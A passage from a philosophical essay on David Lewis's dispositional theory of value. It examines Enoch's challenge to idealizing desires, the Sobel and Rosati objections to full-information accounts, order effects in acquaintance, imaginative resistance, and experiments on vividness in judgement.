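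But it is hard to say what practical reason favours without relying on the idea of value, which Lewis wanted to define in other terms. Johnston may not have needed such a definition. In the same paper he introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts that show a "conceptual dependence on or interdependence with concepts of our responses". Interdependent concepts can help us understand each other even though neither reduces to the other, and that may be all we should expect of a philosophical account. But if practical reason favours valuing friendship because friendship is good, our responses no longer explain its value. Johnston later argued that judging value in any detail requires having been moved by things, which again suggests that acquaintance is a way of finding value.

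### The watch

David Enoch raised the general question in "Why Idealize?" (2005), and Sobel sets it out in some detail before answering it. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what your watch shows. If it did, whatever your watch showed would be correct, and you would have no reason to charge it, or at least not the usual one.

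Enoch thinks the natural reason for improving the conditions in which people respond is always that we expect good conditions to help them get an independent truth right. Lewis can't give this reason in the case of value. He is like someone who thinks a watch determines what time it is but still insists on a fresh battery. If our valuing makes things valuable, it is unclear why the accountant's valuing of farm life after one weekend in June shouldn't do as well as any other.

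Lewis therefore needs a different reason for his condition. He might point out that it gives the right verdicts. Theories that idealize our responses get far more cases right than theories that count whatever people actually want, and Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that they get all of them right. But many other theories could be constructed to give the same verdicts, and Enoch thinks a good theory needs something else to recommend it, because otherwise the condition looks ad hoc.

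Sobel doubts that dispositional theorists added the condition to patch their theories. Someone rigging a theory to produce the answers he already liked would choose conditions whose results he could predict, but a standard complaint about these theories is that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. This is a fair point about motives, but a theorist could still have added the condition because of a few easy cases, such as the doomed marriage to the high school sweetheart, without knowing what it would imply about other cases.

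Enoch admits that getting the verdicts right would be reason enough to idealize if the ideas behind dispositional theories were neutral between actual and idealized responses, but he thinks they favour actual ones. Railton, for example, wanted a person's good to suit and engage her, and Enoch takes this to mean her as she is, not a fully informed version of herself. Sobel replies that people don't usually find their better-informed wishes alien. Parents tell a child to try a food because she might like it, and a visitor who asks a local where to eat isn't giving up his own tastes. If the accountant would love the company of cows, then there is a good sense in which farming suits her, even if she has never given cows much thought.

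Other philosophers prefer to keep to actual desires and interpret them more carefully. On Donald Hubin's view, as Sobel describes it, only a person's actual basic desires count, and her disappointment on getting something is a sign that she never had a basic desire for it. Perhaps the accountant's basic desires are for quiet and physical work, and she chose the farm as a means to them. Acquaintance would then help her choose better means, without being part of what makes anything valuable. This is plausible for many disappointments, but less plausible when imagining a life gives someone a wish that serves nothing she wanted before. Enoch also thinks that Hubin faces a version of the original challenge, since Hubin has to explain why only some actual desires count.

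### What our practice shows

Lewis based his argument for the condition on how people investigate values. Ben-Moshe illustrates this with a man who claims that lifelong solitude is valuable. When we learn that he has little idea what such a life involves, we stop treating him as a competent judge. Lewis might seem only to be taking this practice seriously when he builds acquaintance into the definition of value.

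Enoch accepts that we behave like this but explains it differently. He thinks that ordinary people are realists about value, perhaps implicitly, and that they regard acquaintance as a good way of tracking values that exist independently of it. This would explain the practice even if their realism were false. Similarly, people who consult astrologers take care to get the hour of birth right because they believe in astrology, whether or not it is true.

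In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) doubts that ordinary people are realists. He cites studies in which their judgements about morality and similar matters often do not clearly presuppose objective facts. Among his critics, Attila Tanyi points out that the findings often conflict and may record unconsidered reactions, and Yifan Sun thinks the studies are best read as neutral about realism. Jurjako answers that newer studies have asked people for more reflective judgements, and that neutrality would be enough for him, because Enoch's argument requires ordinary thought to be committed to realism. This seems right as a reply to Enoch. But if our practice is neutral, it doesn't support Lewis either, since it gives no evidence that valuing on full acquaintance makes things valuable.

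Ben-Moshe tries to draw a positive argument from our practice of moral judgment for the theory that an impartial spectator's approval determines what is morally appropriate. People start by approving and disapproving of each other's conduct. They find that their judges are often ill-informed or have something at stake, and come to want approval from someone better placed to judge. In one example, a mother praises her son for a drawing his brother made. The boy may enjoy this at first, but he will probably come to find it unsatisfying and want praise from someone who knows the facts. Since actual approval set the standard at first, Ben-Moshe thinks it reasonable to suppose that approval in better conditions sets it later.

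A realist will probably object to the beginning of this story. Perhaps approval never set the standard, and people were always responding, well or badly, to conduct that was appropriate or inappropriate whether or not anyone approved of it. Ben-Moshe doesn't claim to have ruled this out. He is partly addressing people who already doubt that there are independent moral facts, and for them the story shows how we could come to care about better conditions without believing in such facts.

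### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel's own answer to Enoch is that acquaintance ensures that our attitude is directed at the option as it really is. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and change the order in case the taste of toothpaste affects the first spoonful. They could do all this without knowing which flavour would win or believing that any flavour deserved to win. They are trying to get right how each flavour tastes to her, and her liking then settles which one is her favourite.

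Enoch assumed that anyone who improves conditions for the sake of accuracy must want accuracy about value. The ice-cream test suggests that they may want accuracy about ordinary facts instead. Imagine a club whose rules say that the bar closes when the clock above it shows eleven. A slow clock can't be wrong about closing time, but the members may still want to repair it because they want the bar to close at about eleven. Similarly, our valuing farm life could be what makes it valuable, and we could still have reason to want that valuing to be based on what farm life is like.

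Sobel grants that the accountant wants to be a farmer in an ordinary sense, even if she pictures farming only as it is in June. But if her desire would disappear once she knew about the winters, it isn't a response to what farming is like. People who lose a desire this way often say they never really wanted the thing. Sobel thinks that informed desires are "more genuinely for their object", and that this gives someone who already ties a person's good to her desires a reason to prefer informed ones.

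This rationale suits Lewis particularly well. Sobel mentions another, that informed desires have authority because having more true beliefs makes a person more rational. But that rationale would call for much more information than Lewis does. The accountant could study the history of milk subsidies for a year and be better informed without coming any closer to knowing what it is like to keep cows.

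Smith suggests a further reason for caring about imagination. Bernard Williams thought that people are open to criticism if they don't want something now but would want it if they imagined it vividly. Smith reads this as a demand for coherence, on which someone who is disposed to be pleased when she imagines a thing, because of what the thing is like, should also be disposed to bring it about. This demand doesn't presuppose any independent value. But a man may enjoy imagining his landlord's humiliation without being open to criticism for having no inclination to bring it about.

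In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintained that his challenge still stood. Sobel's answer leaves a question about authority. Even if a desire formed in full knowledge of farming is more truly a desire for farming, it doesn't follow that such desires determine what is good. In *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, Hallvard Lillehammer asks a related question, whether our own responses determine which conditions have authority. If they do, we have to ask which conditions those responses must meet, and the same question arises about those conditions. If they don't, at least one normative fact seems not to depend on our responses, and dispositional theorists had hoped to avoid such facts.

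Sobel could reply that he doesn't need to show this much to answer Enoch's original challenge. Enoch argued that even someone who accepts that our desires determine what is good has no reason to idealize them. That person already treats desires as authoritative and needs only a reason to prefer some desires to others, which Sobel provides. However, his answer gives a realist no reason to abandon realism, because an accurate understanding of farming is just as useful to someone trying to detect a value that is already there. Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that idealized attitudes are central to subjectivism, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

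### The version that survives

Enoch also considers a revisionary defence. A theorist could concede that ordinary thought about value is realist, hold that this realism is confused, and offer a dispositional definition as a replacement that keeps as much of ordinary thought as possible. Enoch admits that his argument does not undermine this defence, and concludes only that revisionary theories are the ones likely to be able to justify their idealization. Sobel observes that Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so Enoch's concession covers many of the best-known theories of the kind he was attacking.

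Enoch's objection to idealizing applies to Lewis only in part. Lewis called his definition analytic, which sounds like a claim about what we already mean by "value", but he also granted that the things we are disposed to value deserve the name only loosely speaking. If he is proposing that we keep using the word for the nearest thing there is, Enoch has no objection to his idealizing. But if he is appealing to our practice to show that people meant this all along, he has a harder task, because Enoch's realist explanation of the practice is at least as good as his.

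The revisionary version still needs Sobel's point. If people cared about acquaintance because they thought it revealed independent values, and there are no such values, it isn't obvious why acquaintance would belong in the replacement. Someone who gives up astrology no longer needs to know the exact hour of her birth. Jurjako, defending a theory of reasons for action, prefers a comparison with colour. The science of vision may persuade us that objects have colours only in relation to perceivers, but we will still take a curtain to the window before buying it. Sobel's point helps to explain why value might be more like colour than like astrology. Even if farm life has no value independently of us, what it is like doesn't depend on what we believe about it, and we have a reason to find out before we decide whether we want it.

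Tanyi doubts the comparison with colour. He thinks nothing very important changes if we revise our view of colours, but reasons that depend on our responses might turn out not to be reasons at all. Sun has a similar worry about morality, since the point of talking about moral reasons may be that they apply to people regardless of what those people want. Jurjako expects our moral practices to survive the discovery that there are no independent moral reasons, but he calls this a hunch and knows of no studies that test it. The worry seems less serious for a value like farm life. The accountant could accept that farm life is valuable only because people like her would want it, and still care a good deal about whether she is one of those people.

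Jurjako thinks idealization is justified chiefly because it lets us distinguish what seems to be a reason from what is one. This supports having some condition, but not acquaintance in particular, since a theory about what people would want after a good night's sleep would also allow for error. His own condition is rationality, so on his account a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact when she is rational. He motivates idealization with Williams's example of a person who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink a glass of petrol by mistake. She would lose interest in the glass if she knew what was in it, without having to imagine drinking it.

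Acquaintance matters when knowing such facts is not enough, and on Sobel's rationale it matters only insofar as it gives an accurate impression of what the option would be like. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses its justification if it can't guarantee such an impression, though in 1994 he had doubted that anyone could have an accurate impression of all the lives open to her.

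## Whether one mind can be acquainted with rival lives

Railton's Ideal Advisor would have to know from the inside what the farm, the city career, and every other life open to the accountant are like. Three philosophers argued that nobody could know all this and still be in a position to advise her. Sobel concluded in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that the full-information approach is unworkable. Connie Rosati argued in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that the idea of such an advisor is incoherent. Don Loeb largely agreed with Sobel in "Full-Information Theories of Individual Good" (1995), and added objections about how people actually learn. All three were concerned with what is good for a person. Lewis was defining value in general, but his definition also depends on acquaintance, so it may face the same problem.

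### Rosati's argument

Some comparisons are easy. Someone who wants to know whether she prefers licorice or peach ice cream can taste both. Eating the licorice doesn't give her different tastes, so the same person judges the two flavours. Norlin contrasts this with one of Rosati's examples, a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Anyone who makes that choice is also choosing whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or choke them off. Rosati's argument about such choices goes roughly as follows:

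1. What is good for a person is what her Ideal Advisor would want for her, and the advisor must fully appreciate every life open to her.
2. Fully appreciating a life takes a certain sort of character.
3. Some of the lives open to her take characters that exclude one another.
4. So the advisor must be able to take on characters that exclude one another.
5. Preferring one such life to another takes a settled character of one's own.
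6. Someone who could take on all these characters would have no settled character.
7. So the advisor has no standpoint from which to prefer one of these lives, and the theory can't say which is better for the person.

If appreciating a life takes a certain character, one advisor may be unable to appreciate rival lives. An obtuse man at dinner might tell a friend that her new business will fail, enjoy being frank, and not notice that she has gone quiet. A sympathetic advisor who imagines his evening will notice the friend's silence. She can remind herself that he doesn't, but then she is still thinking about the silence, which is absent from his experience. An obtuse advisor who imagines a sympathetic person's afternoon with a grieving friend will probably imagine a dull one, because he misses what the sympathetic person would notice.

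Still, people can imagine outlooks unlike their own to some extent. Novelists write convincing characters who notice much less than they do. A woman of forty may remember how little she cared at fourteen about her mother's feelings, and so have some idea of what obtuseness is like, though she is no longer obtuse. Rosati's claim that one person cannot be fully acquainted with rival lives is most plausible if "fully" is read strictly, and the theories she was attacking do seem to need a strict reading.

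The claim that the advisor would have no settled character also looks doubtful at first, because an actor can play a saint and a murderer in the same season and still know which part she prefers. Rosati could reply that the actor keeps her own character throughout and so never fully appreciates either life. On this argument, the advisor can appreciate lives unlike her own more fully only by keeping less of herself, which leaves less of her to have a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. That seems fair, but anyone who defines a person's good by the advisor's wishes should be able to say what the advisor is like.

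Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, accepts the argument and gives a shorter version of it. To decide which way of experiencing an event is best, the advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view simultaneously, which nobody can do. This version is easier to resist. People can compare the tastes of chocolate and strawberry by tasting one and remembering the other, even though they can't give full attention to both at once. Rosati's deeper point is that, unlike the taster, someone who goes from one life to another may not stay the same.

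### Three ways to inform the advisor

Sobel considered how the advisor might come to know the lives she has to compare. She could learn about them by report, or live them one after another, with or without amnesia in between.

If she learns by report, she stays as she is and receives a complete description of each life. The objection is that people can't evaluate some lives without experiencing them. From a description, she can learn that a monk finds silence absorbing and is glad he took his vows, but she may not learn what it is like to find silence absorbing. If she also learns that a nightclub owner is just as glad of his choice, she has favourable verdicts from two very different judges and no obvious way to compare them. Lewis can't reply that a good enough description would contain everything relevant to evaluating a life, whether or not it conveyed what the life is like, because he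 thinks that people who can't picture a thing are poor judges of it.

If an advisor lived the rival lives one after another, first as the monk, then as the nightclub owner, and so on, and remembered everything, she would have experience of each, but her memories would change the later lives. Suppose one of them belongs to a man who has never left the valley where he was born and doesn't know that other people live differently. An advisor who remembers thirty years in Lisbon can move to the valley, but she can't find out what it is like to have known nothing else. She would get to know the life of an experienced visitor instead of the life she was supposed to evaluate. Similarly, if her father dies young in every life, his death may devastate her the first time and seem almost familiar by the fifth.

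On the amnesia model, the advisor forgets each life before she begins the next, and all her memories return at the end. crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of a summary of Sobel's objections on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that Sobel presents this as the most plausible model. The advisor can now experience the man's life in the valley as he does, because she has forgotten Lisbon while she lives it. But when her memories return, suddenly recalling a life from one evaluative perspective may be very different from having lived it from another. Because she also remembers Lisbon, the valley may now strike her as cramped or idyllic, though the man who lived there never found it either.

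Even a very good memory would not solve this problem, because it would give the advisor facts about how she once responded without bringing back the responses. A woman who has recovered from a long depression can correctly remember that everything seemed pointless to her without finding everything pointless now. The advisor could likewise remember correctly that she loved silence as a monk and hated it as a nightclub owner. She would then be in the same position as someone who has to decide between two reports, though both reports would be her own.

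According to crazy88, Sobel also suggests that regaining the memory of so many lives might drive the advisor insane. A theorist can stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the accountant for their wishes to determine the accountant's good would go mad. A sane advisor would then be too unlike the accountant to advise her.

A further worry is that an advisor who has lived at or beyond the height of human ability might decide that her actual self would be better off dead. People sometimes judge life after a serious brain injury this way, by comparing it with the life before. Such a judgement may reflect the contrast between the two lives more than how bad the second one is. This worry hardly affects Lewis's theory, which appeals to an ordinary person who has imagined something very well.

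Loeb's objections concern the process of becoming informed. Learning enough about all the rival lives would take many lifetimes, and going over the same material repeatedly can make a person bored, bitter or indifferent, so her reaction may depend partly on how often she has reviewed it. New information can also change her judgement after she thought she had finished. A theorist could avoid some of this by requiring only the knowledge available in her own day, but Loeb thought this would make what is good for her depend implausibly on the state of science. Smoking was bad for patients in 1900 even if their doctors didn't know that cigarettes cause cancer.

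Many of these difficulties come from limits of human psychology, and a defender of full information could reply that the ideal advisor needn't have those limits. This reply helps with boredom and shortage of time. But an advisor who never tires or goes mad is less like the accountant, and the theory uses the advisor's responses because they are supposed to be the accountant's own.

### When the order matters

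A small example shows how these problems affect a definition of what is better for someone. A talented violinist of twenty-five could spend her life touring or could join a small religious community that keeps silence for most of the day. Suppose she becomes as thoroughly acquainted with both lives as a person can, and that whichever life comes first shapes how she takes the second. If she starts with the community, she learns to enjoy silence and routine, and touring then seems noisy and vain. If she starts with touring, she gets used to audiences and new cities, and the community seems like confinement. The numbers show how strongly she favours each life once she is acquainted with both:

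| Order of acquaintance | Community | Touring | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community, then touring | 7 | 4 | Community |
| Touring, then community | 4 | 7 | Touring |

On one definition, one life is better for her than another if and only if she would prefer the first if she were fully acquainted with both. She is fully acquainted with both in every row of the table, so the definition doesn't determine which row to use.

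Lewis's own theory of "would" statements makes the result more precise. Roughly, he held that "if *A* were true, *B* would be true" is true when *B* holds in all the possible *A*-situations most like the actual one. He discussed an old example about the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. It isn't true that if they had been compatriots, both would have been French, or that both would have been Italian, because neither possibility is closer to the facts. Similarly, if the two orders of acquaintance are equally close to the violinist's actual situation, it isn't true that she would prefer the community, or that she would prefer touring. It also isn't true that she would be indifferent, since she has a clear preference under either order. So the definition neither ranks one life above the other nor makes them equally good.

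One order might be closer than the other, for example if she lives across the road from the community and would naturally get to know it first. The definition would then yield an answer, but it would be odd if where she lives determined which life was better for her.

Age raises the same difficulty, because what a person cares about changes over the years. Her fully informed self at twenty-five may disagree with her fully informed self at fifty. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. As crazy88 explains, choosing one voice looks arbitrary, combining them requires a way to make trade-offs, and the claim that they would all agree needs an argument. The philosopher David Velleman raised a related objection about the many ways of presenting the same facts to someone.

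In the violinist's case, living either life would make her prefer it, so she will probably be content whichever she chooses. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers the opposite case, in which a person will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. If her preferences determine what is better for her, she seems to have no stable standard to use. Bykvist argues that the problem gets worse if we also hold that desires determine what is good for us, because the two principles together threaten to make the account incoherent.

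### Whether the argument reaches Lewis

Lewis's definition applies to each supposed value separately, so it doesn't rank lives. A sheet of paper would burn if lit and turn to pulp if soaked, even though it couldn't do both at once. Similarly, the violinist might value the community if she were acquainted with it, and value touring if she were acquainted with that, and both lives would then be values for her.

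As a pluralist, Lewis doesn't have to say which of the two is better, either. Nolan shows that Lewis took seriously the idea that some moral dilemmas have no right answer. Lewis thought that even a single virtue could require conflicting actions, as loyalty might when two old friends divorce and each wants the same person's support. He probably wouldn't have minded a theory that left the community and touring unranked. His definition covers what is a value, not what is better, so he doesn't accept the pair of principles that Bykvist finds dangerous. Someone who added a preference-based theory of betterness to Lewis's account would have to deal with them.

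This is a good defence, but it doesn't make the order of acquaintance irrelevant. After years of touring, the violinist might not value the community at all, however well she imagined it. Under the definition, whether the community is a value for her depends on how she would respond if she were fully acquainted with it, but the definition doesn't specify what else she should have lived through first. The natural answer is to start from the person she is now, who has tried neither life. But if she tours for twenty years and becomes a different sort of person, the definition may then give a different result. Lewis already allowed value to vary between people with different dispositions, so he could perhaps let it vary over one person's life. But at forty-five she may think that she was mistaken at twenty-five to value the community. Lewis would have to tell her that perhaps she wasn't mistaken,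 and that what is a value for her has changed.

Lewis's limit to what is humanly possible also helps, but it is ambiguous. It might mean the fullest acquaintance possible for this particular person. A sympathetic woman would then only have to imagine the obtuse life as well as a sympathetic woman can, and Rosati's argument would not apply. But she might fail to value a life simply because she can't imagine it well. The limit might instead mean the fullest acquaintance possible for any human being. She might then have to become obtuse to achieve it, and the response that counted would belong to someone she has never been. The first reading suits Lewis better because it keeps value tied to dispositions people already have, but it gives up some of the authority that full acquaintance was supposed to provide.

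Comparison can also be part of what people value. Someone may want to want a quiet life *rather than* a famous one, and Lewis allows anything people can desire to be a value. It is hard to see how she could be fully acquainted with living quietly rather than famously if she had imagined only the quiet life. If the order in which she imagines the two lives makes a difference, Lewis's definition gives no clear answer about this value either. He could accept that result for a few comparative values, but it would be more serious if many of the things people care about were comparative.

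### Attempts at repair

A theorist who wants to say which life is better for someone needs to change the definition. One proposal is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if the advisor must know everything about the person's options. If the advisor needs to know only what the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. Rosati speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

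This removes the need for an advisor who can take on any character. It doesn't solve the violinist's case, because she takes in no more than one person can and still reverses her preference. A limit might even make the order of impressions matter more, because someone who can take in only so many may be influenced most by the first ones.

Another proposal is to compare lives in pairs. Ten lives make forty-five pairs, and the advisor would never have to keep more than two lives in mind. But the violinist's preference reverses even when she compares only two lives. The results from different pairs may also be inconsistent. She might prefer farming to touring, touring to life at sea, and life at sea to farming, because each comparison slightly changes her tastes. If we give two points for each win and one for each tie, the three lives tie at two points each, although she had a clear preference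 in every pair.

The advisor could instead replay the lives, forgetting everything else each time, and say which one *felt* better to the person living it. Different advisors might well agree, because how pleasant a life was at the time doesn't depend on who remembers it later. But the advisor would then be reporting a fact about how pleasant the lives were, not forming a preference that makes one of them better, and the theory would become a kind of hedonism. A cruel man's life might also rank highest if he enjoyed it enough, though few people would want that life for themselves.

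A more promising repair is to count one life as better only if the person would prefer it on every order of acquaintance. The violinist would presumably prefer either of her two lives to thirty years in prison, whatever order she imagined them in, so the definition still ranks both above prison. It doesn't rank the community against touring, and this may be the right result. Suppose the community started holding concerts, which raised its score by one point on both orders. She would then favour it by eight to four on one order, and touring by seven to five on the other. If the two lives had been equally good, the improvement would have made the community better. Since her preference still depends on the order, the lives seem too different to rank, which is how many people think about their own choice of career.

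If a verdict must hold for every order of acquaintance, a single odd order can block it. Someone could become acquainted with ten lives in more than three and a half million orders, and some of these might leave her with very strange preferences. The theorist will want to exclude those orders, but must do so without assuming which preferences are sensible, since that would make the definition of value circular.

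Voting would reduce the influence of the odd orders. crazy88 describes a parliament made up of versions of one person, developed from different starting ages and along different paths, who bargain and vote on her choices. They can reach a decision without any member having to live every life, which avoids the amnesia model. But then no member can compare her own life with all the others from experience. Majority preferences can also be cyclic, as the violinist's were. If most of the possible paths would drive the person mad, a parliament chosen at random would have a mad majority. These faults are less serious because crazy88 proposes the parliament as a way of finding out what someone values, not as a definition of it. A method can be useful if it is usually about right, though a definition can't be wrong about what it defines.

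Shemmer's own repair restricts what the informed self may reasonably want for the actual person. After rejecting three other readings of Railton, he proposes that something is good for a person only if her informed self could justify wanting her to want it. The justification must make sense, at least in principle, to her or to someone she has good reason to trust. The informed self can justify such a want for someone about to drink petrol, because anyone could check what is in the glass and the person wants to live. But suppose the only ice cream a man has ever eaten is chocolate, and his informed self has tried vanilla and loves it. In Shemmer's view, this liking gives the man no reason to want vanilla, because it doesn't serve any aim he already has.

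Shemmer says that even if the informed self reported that vanilla gives a kind of delight the man already wants, nobody could verify that the two delights felt alike. The informed self's preferences may also keep changing, because there is always another moment of life to learn from. Shemmer therefore allows only advice that rests on the person's own aims, including those he should have, and on publicly available information. He thinks this version avoids Sobel's and Rosati's arguments, though he doesn't show how. Presumably it does because the informed self no longer has to choose between rival lives by how they felt.

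Shemmer admits that the results clash with intuition. He imagines being in the mood for an action film, seeing the latest Bond film and hating it, though it is a good film of its kind. He would have had a great time at a serious drama if he had wanted to see one. Most people would say that his evening would have gone better if he had seen the drama, but his version of the theory can't support that judgment. Adopting this version would be even worse for Lewis, because what the accountant learns by imagining the company of cows would count only if it served something she already wanted. Acquaintance could then never show her a new value.

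The demand for verification also seems too strict. If the man has liked all ten restaurants a friend has recommended, he has a good reason to try the eleventh, though neither of them can check that food tastes the same to both. He could have the same sort of reason to trust his informed self about vanilla.

### Whether the person would care

Rosati has another objection, which would apply even if the Ideal Advisor were coherent. She thinks a person's good must connect with what the person cares about, and the advisor may care about different things. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathize with the friends to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and might therefore want her to be gentler. But if the woman has no empathy herself, her advisor's wishes may not matter to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order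 chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of himself who is obsessed with chocolate would like him to.

Shemmer notes that Rosati is not sure how much this proves. Rosati allows that the advisor's reactions could have authority for us if the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for it. A person who wonders whether she is missing something has some reason to listen to a version of herself who isn't missing it. But Rosati worries that becoming fully informed would change the person so much that she might acquire character traits she ought not to have.

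Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts against both parts of this worry. Rosati objected that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. The blunt woman may wish she were kinder, and her advisor can take that wish into account. This reply works particularly well for Lewis, because he already takes valuing to be wanting to have different desires.

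Beaulieu also argues that the changes involved in becoming informed are beneficial, which is harder to establish. If "beneficial" means that the informed self would approve of the changes, then the argument assumes the informed self's authority, which it is supposed to defend. If it means something else, we need another account of what is good for a person. The woman's own ideals could sometimes supply a standard. If she already wished she had more empathy, for example, gaining it would be an improvement by that standard. If she has neither empathy nor any wish for it, Lewis can still say that gentleness is a value for most people, but he may have to exclude her from the "we" for whom it is a value.

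## Whether there is a correct way to imagine an option

Even if the accountant never had to compare the farm with another life, she would still have to decide how to picture it. On many dairy farms, the farmer takes each calf from its mother soon after birth to sell the milk. The accountant can imagine this as a job she does one cold morning with the tractor running, or she can try to imagine it from the cow's side. She can also read a paragraph about it, look at a photograph, or see it as a line in the accounts. None of these has to include anything false, but some may leave her much keener on the farm than others.

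In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) objects to Brandt's method of testing desires by exposing people to vivid representations of the relevant facts. A person can represent the same facts in different media and from different viewpoints, and these representations may arouse different desires. Nothing in the facts makes one representation the correct one, so there may be no single thing she would want if she represented them vividly. Giving her more information wouldn't help, since she could represent the new facts in many ways too.

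The pictures in people's heads may not simply copy what they show, so they may have no better claim than words to be correct. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* describes Jake Quilty-Dunn's argument that vision can't represent objects in a purely picture-like way, because it divides a scene into separate things. Even a simple copy would show a scene from one viewpoint, and the view from the gate is no more accurate than the view from the barn.

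Lewis's condition requires imagination, so it rules out the line in the accounts. But the accountant still has to choose a viewpoint and what to imagine. A year on a farm contains more than five thousand waking hours, of which she might imagine thirty or forty in any detail. A novelist could make the same year seem attractive or miserable by choosing different hours, without inventing anything.

### Vivid awareness that misleads

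Vividly imagining some facts seems to distort people's responses. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard suggested that someone who vividly realized what happens inside people as they digest food might no longer want to eat in company. An honest official might start taking bribes if he dwelt on what he could enjoy with the money. We would hardly conclude that dinner with friends is worse than it seemed, or that the official had been irrational to stay honest.

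Brandt could reply that his process involves repeated exposure, and that disgust often fades with repetition. Medical students get used to dissecting bodies. This reply may work for the dinner example, but the official's temptation could grow each time he pictured the house he might buy.

Lewis has a better reply, because he defines valuing as desiring to desire. The disgusted diner probably wishes he had his appetite for company back, in which case he still values company. The official may want the money and hate himself for wanting it. Lewis can also consider the comforts separately from the dishonest way of getting them, and it is not strange to call a comfortable house a value.

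The reply fails if vivid awareness changes what people want to want. After a year of picturing the house, the official might decide that his honesty was only timidity and be glad to lose it. Lewis could not dismiss this response just because it came from dwelling on something, since on his theory we find out what we value by dwelling on things.

### Outlooks that people resist imagining

Sometimes a person can't, or won't, imagine the option in the relevant way at all. Stokes (2006), in *The Evaluative Character of Imaginative Resistance*, describes a time traveller called Alvin who is nearly 250 years old and owns a talking pig. He has yellow skin, a swollen nose and eleven black teeth. Readers accept all of this but balk when the narrator adds that Alvin is very handsome. They also balk if a story tells them that Mrs Grimley did a good thing when she drowned her newborn baby for being a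 girl. They can easily imagine that she did it, or that her neighbours approved, but they resist imagining that it *was* good. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance.

Gregory Currie explained the moral cases by saying that fiction often asks us to have something like desires in imagination, as well as something like beliefs. A reader can suppose that killing baby girls is good, as she might suppose that 2 + 2 = 5, but she won't desire the killing even in imagination. Stokes thinks desire is the wrong attitude, since people often judge things good or bad without any corresponding desire. He replaces it with valuing, which Lewis defines as desiring to desire. To imagine that the drowning was good, the reader would have to desire, in imagination, to desire such things. She would then have to imagine being a certain kind of person, and her own values limit which kinds of person she can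 imagine being.

This explanation works better for Mrs Grimley than for Alvin. Someone who thinks she is too easily charmed by handsome men might want not to be drawn to them, yet still see that they are handsome. So it isn't obvious that imagining Alvin as handsome involves desiring to desire anything. But the moral cases are the main threat to Lewis's theory.

Suppose a woman wants to know whether a code of honour that requires a man to answer an insult with a duel has any value. She can imagine the field at dawn, the pistols and the widow. She can also imagine that the duellists think they are doing right. She need not resist imagining any of this, and Lewis could say that it is all the acquaintance she needs. But part of what it is like to live by the code is that fighting seems right and refusing seems shameful. If she leaves this out, she may be imagining the duel as it would be for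 a visitor from another century. If she has to include it, her own values may keep her from becoming acquainted with the code.

Stokes deliberately leaves open whether people who resist are unwilling or unable to imagine what the story requires. The difference is important for Lewis's definition, which concerns how the woman would respond if she did imagine living by the code. If she is merely unwilling, the definition still applies, and her reluctance only makes her response harder to discover. If she is unable, her fullest possible acquaintance with the code is rather poor, but her rejection of it still counts.

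We may be content with that result for duelling, but it is less attractive in other cases. A man's upbringing might leave him so disgusted by marriages between people of different races that he can't imagine such a marriage as a good one. His prejudice would then prevent the imagining that might change his mind. Lewis could reply that other people easily imagine these marriages as good, so the man falls well short of the fullest acquaintance humanly possible. But duellists easily imagined duels as honourable, so by the same standard the woman falls short too. Lewis needs a reason to require the man, but not the woman, to overcome resistance, and he can't cite the man's prejudice as that reason without already relying on a view about what is valuable.

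Resistance also makes Lewis's method less reliable. Some readers report no trouble imagining that Mrs Grimley did well. Stokes suggests that many of them are mistaken, and are only supposing that the drowning was good or imagining the events without the evaluation. Someone could similarly believe that she had fairly considered the duellist's outlook when she had barely imagined it. Others really can put their own values in the background, though Stokes thinks people differ in how well they do this. But a woman who imaginatively desires to desire a life of honour then has to work out whether she also really desires to desire it, which may be hard to tell while she is still absorbed in the exercise.

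### Experiments on vividness and focus

Psychologists have tested whether vividness changes people's judgements when the relevant facts stay the same. In 1986, Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis asked people to act as jurors and decide whether a Mrs Johnson was fit to keep her seven-year-old son. Everyone got the same eight arguments for her and eight against. For one group, the favourable arguments included colourful but irrelevant details. For example, the argument that Mrs Johnson made sure her son brushed his teeth included the detail that his toothbrush looked like Darth Vader. For the other group, the unfavourable arguments included such details instead. The first group rated her suitability at 5.8 out of 10 on average, and the second at 4.3.

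*Beyond the Obvious*, a paper on mental imagery and decision making, cites this experiment among others as evidence that vivid information carries disproportionate weight. But when Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982, they found that most experiments had shown little or no effect of vividness on judgement. In experiments that Taylor published with Rebecca Collins and others in 1988, people thought colourful messages were more persuasive, but the messages didn't change their opinions any more than plain ones did.

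The evidence about focus is similar. In a 1988 study by Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz, students said how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The correlation between their answers was close to zero when the happiness question came first, but 0.66 (where 1 is a perfect correlation) when the dating question came first. Thinking about dates seems to have led the students to judge their whole lives by them. However, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi combined the results of many such studies in 2005 and found that the order of the questions usually made only a small difference.

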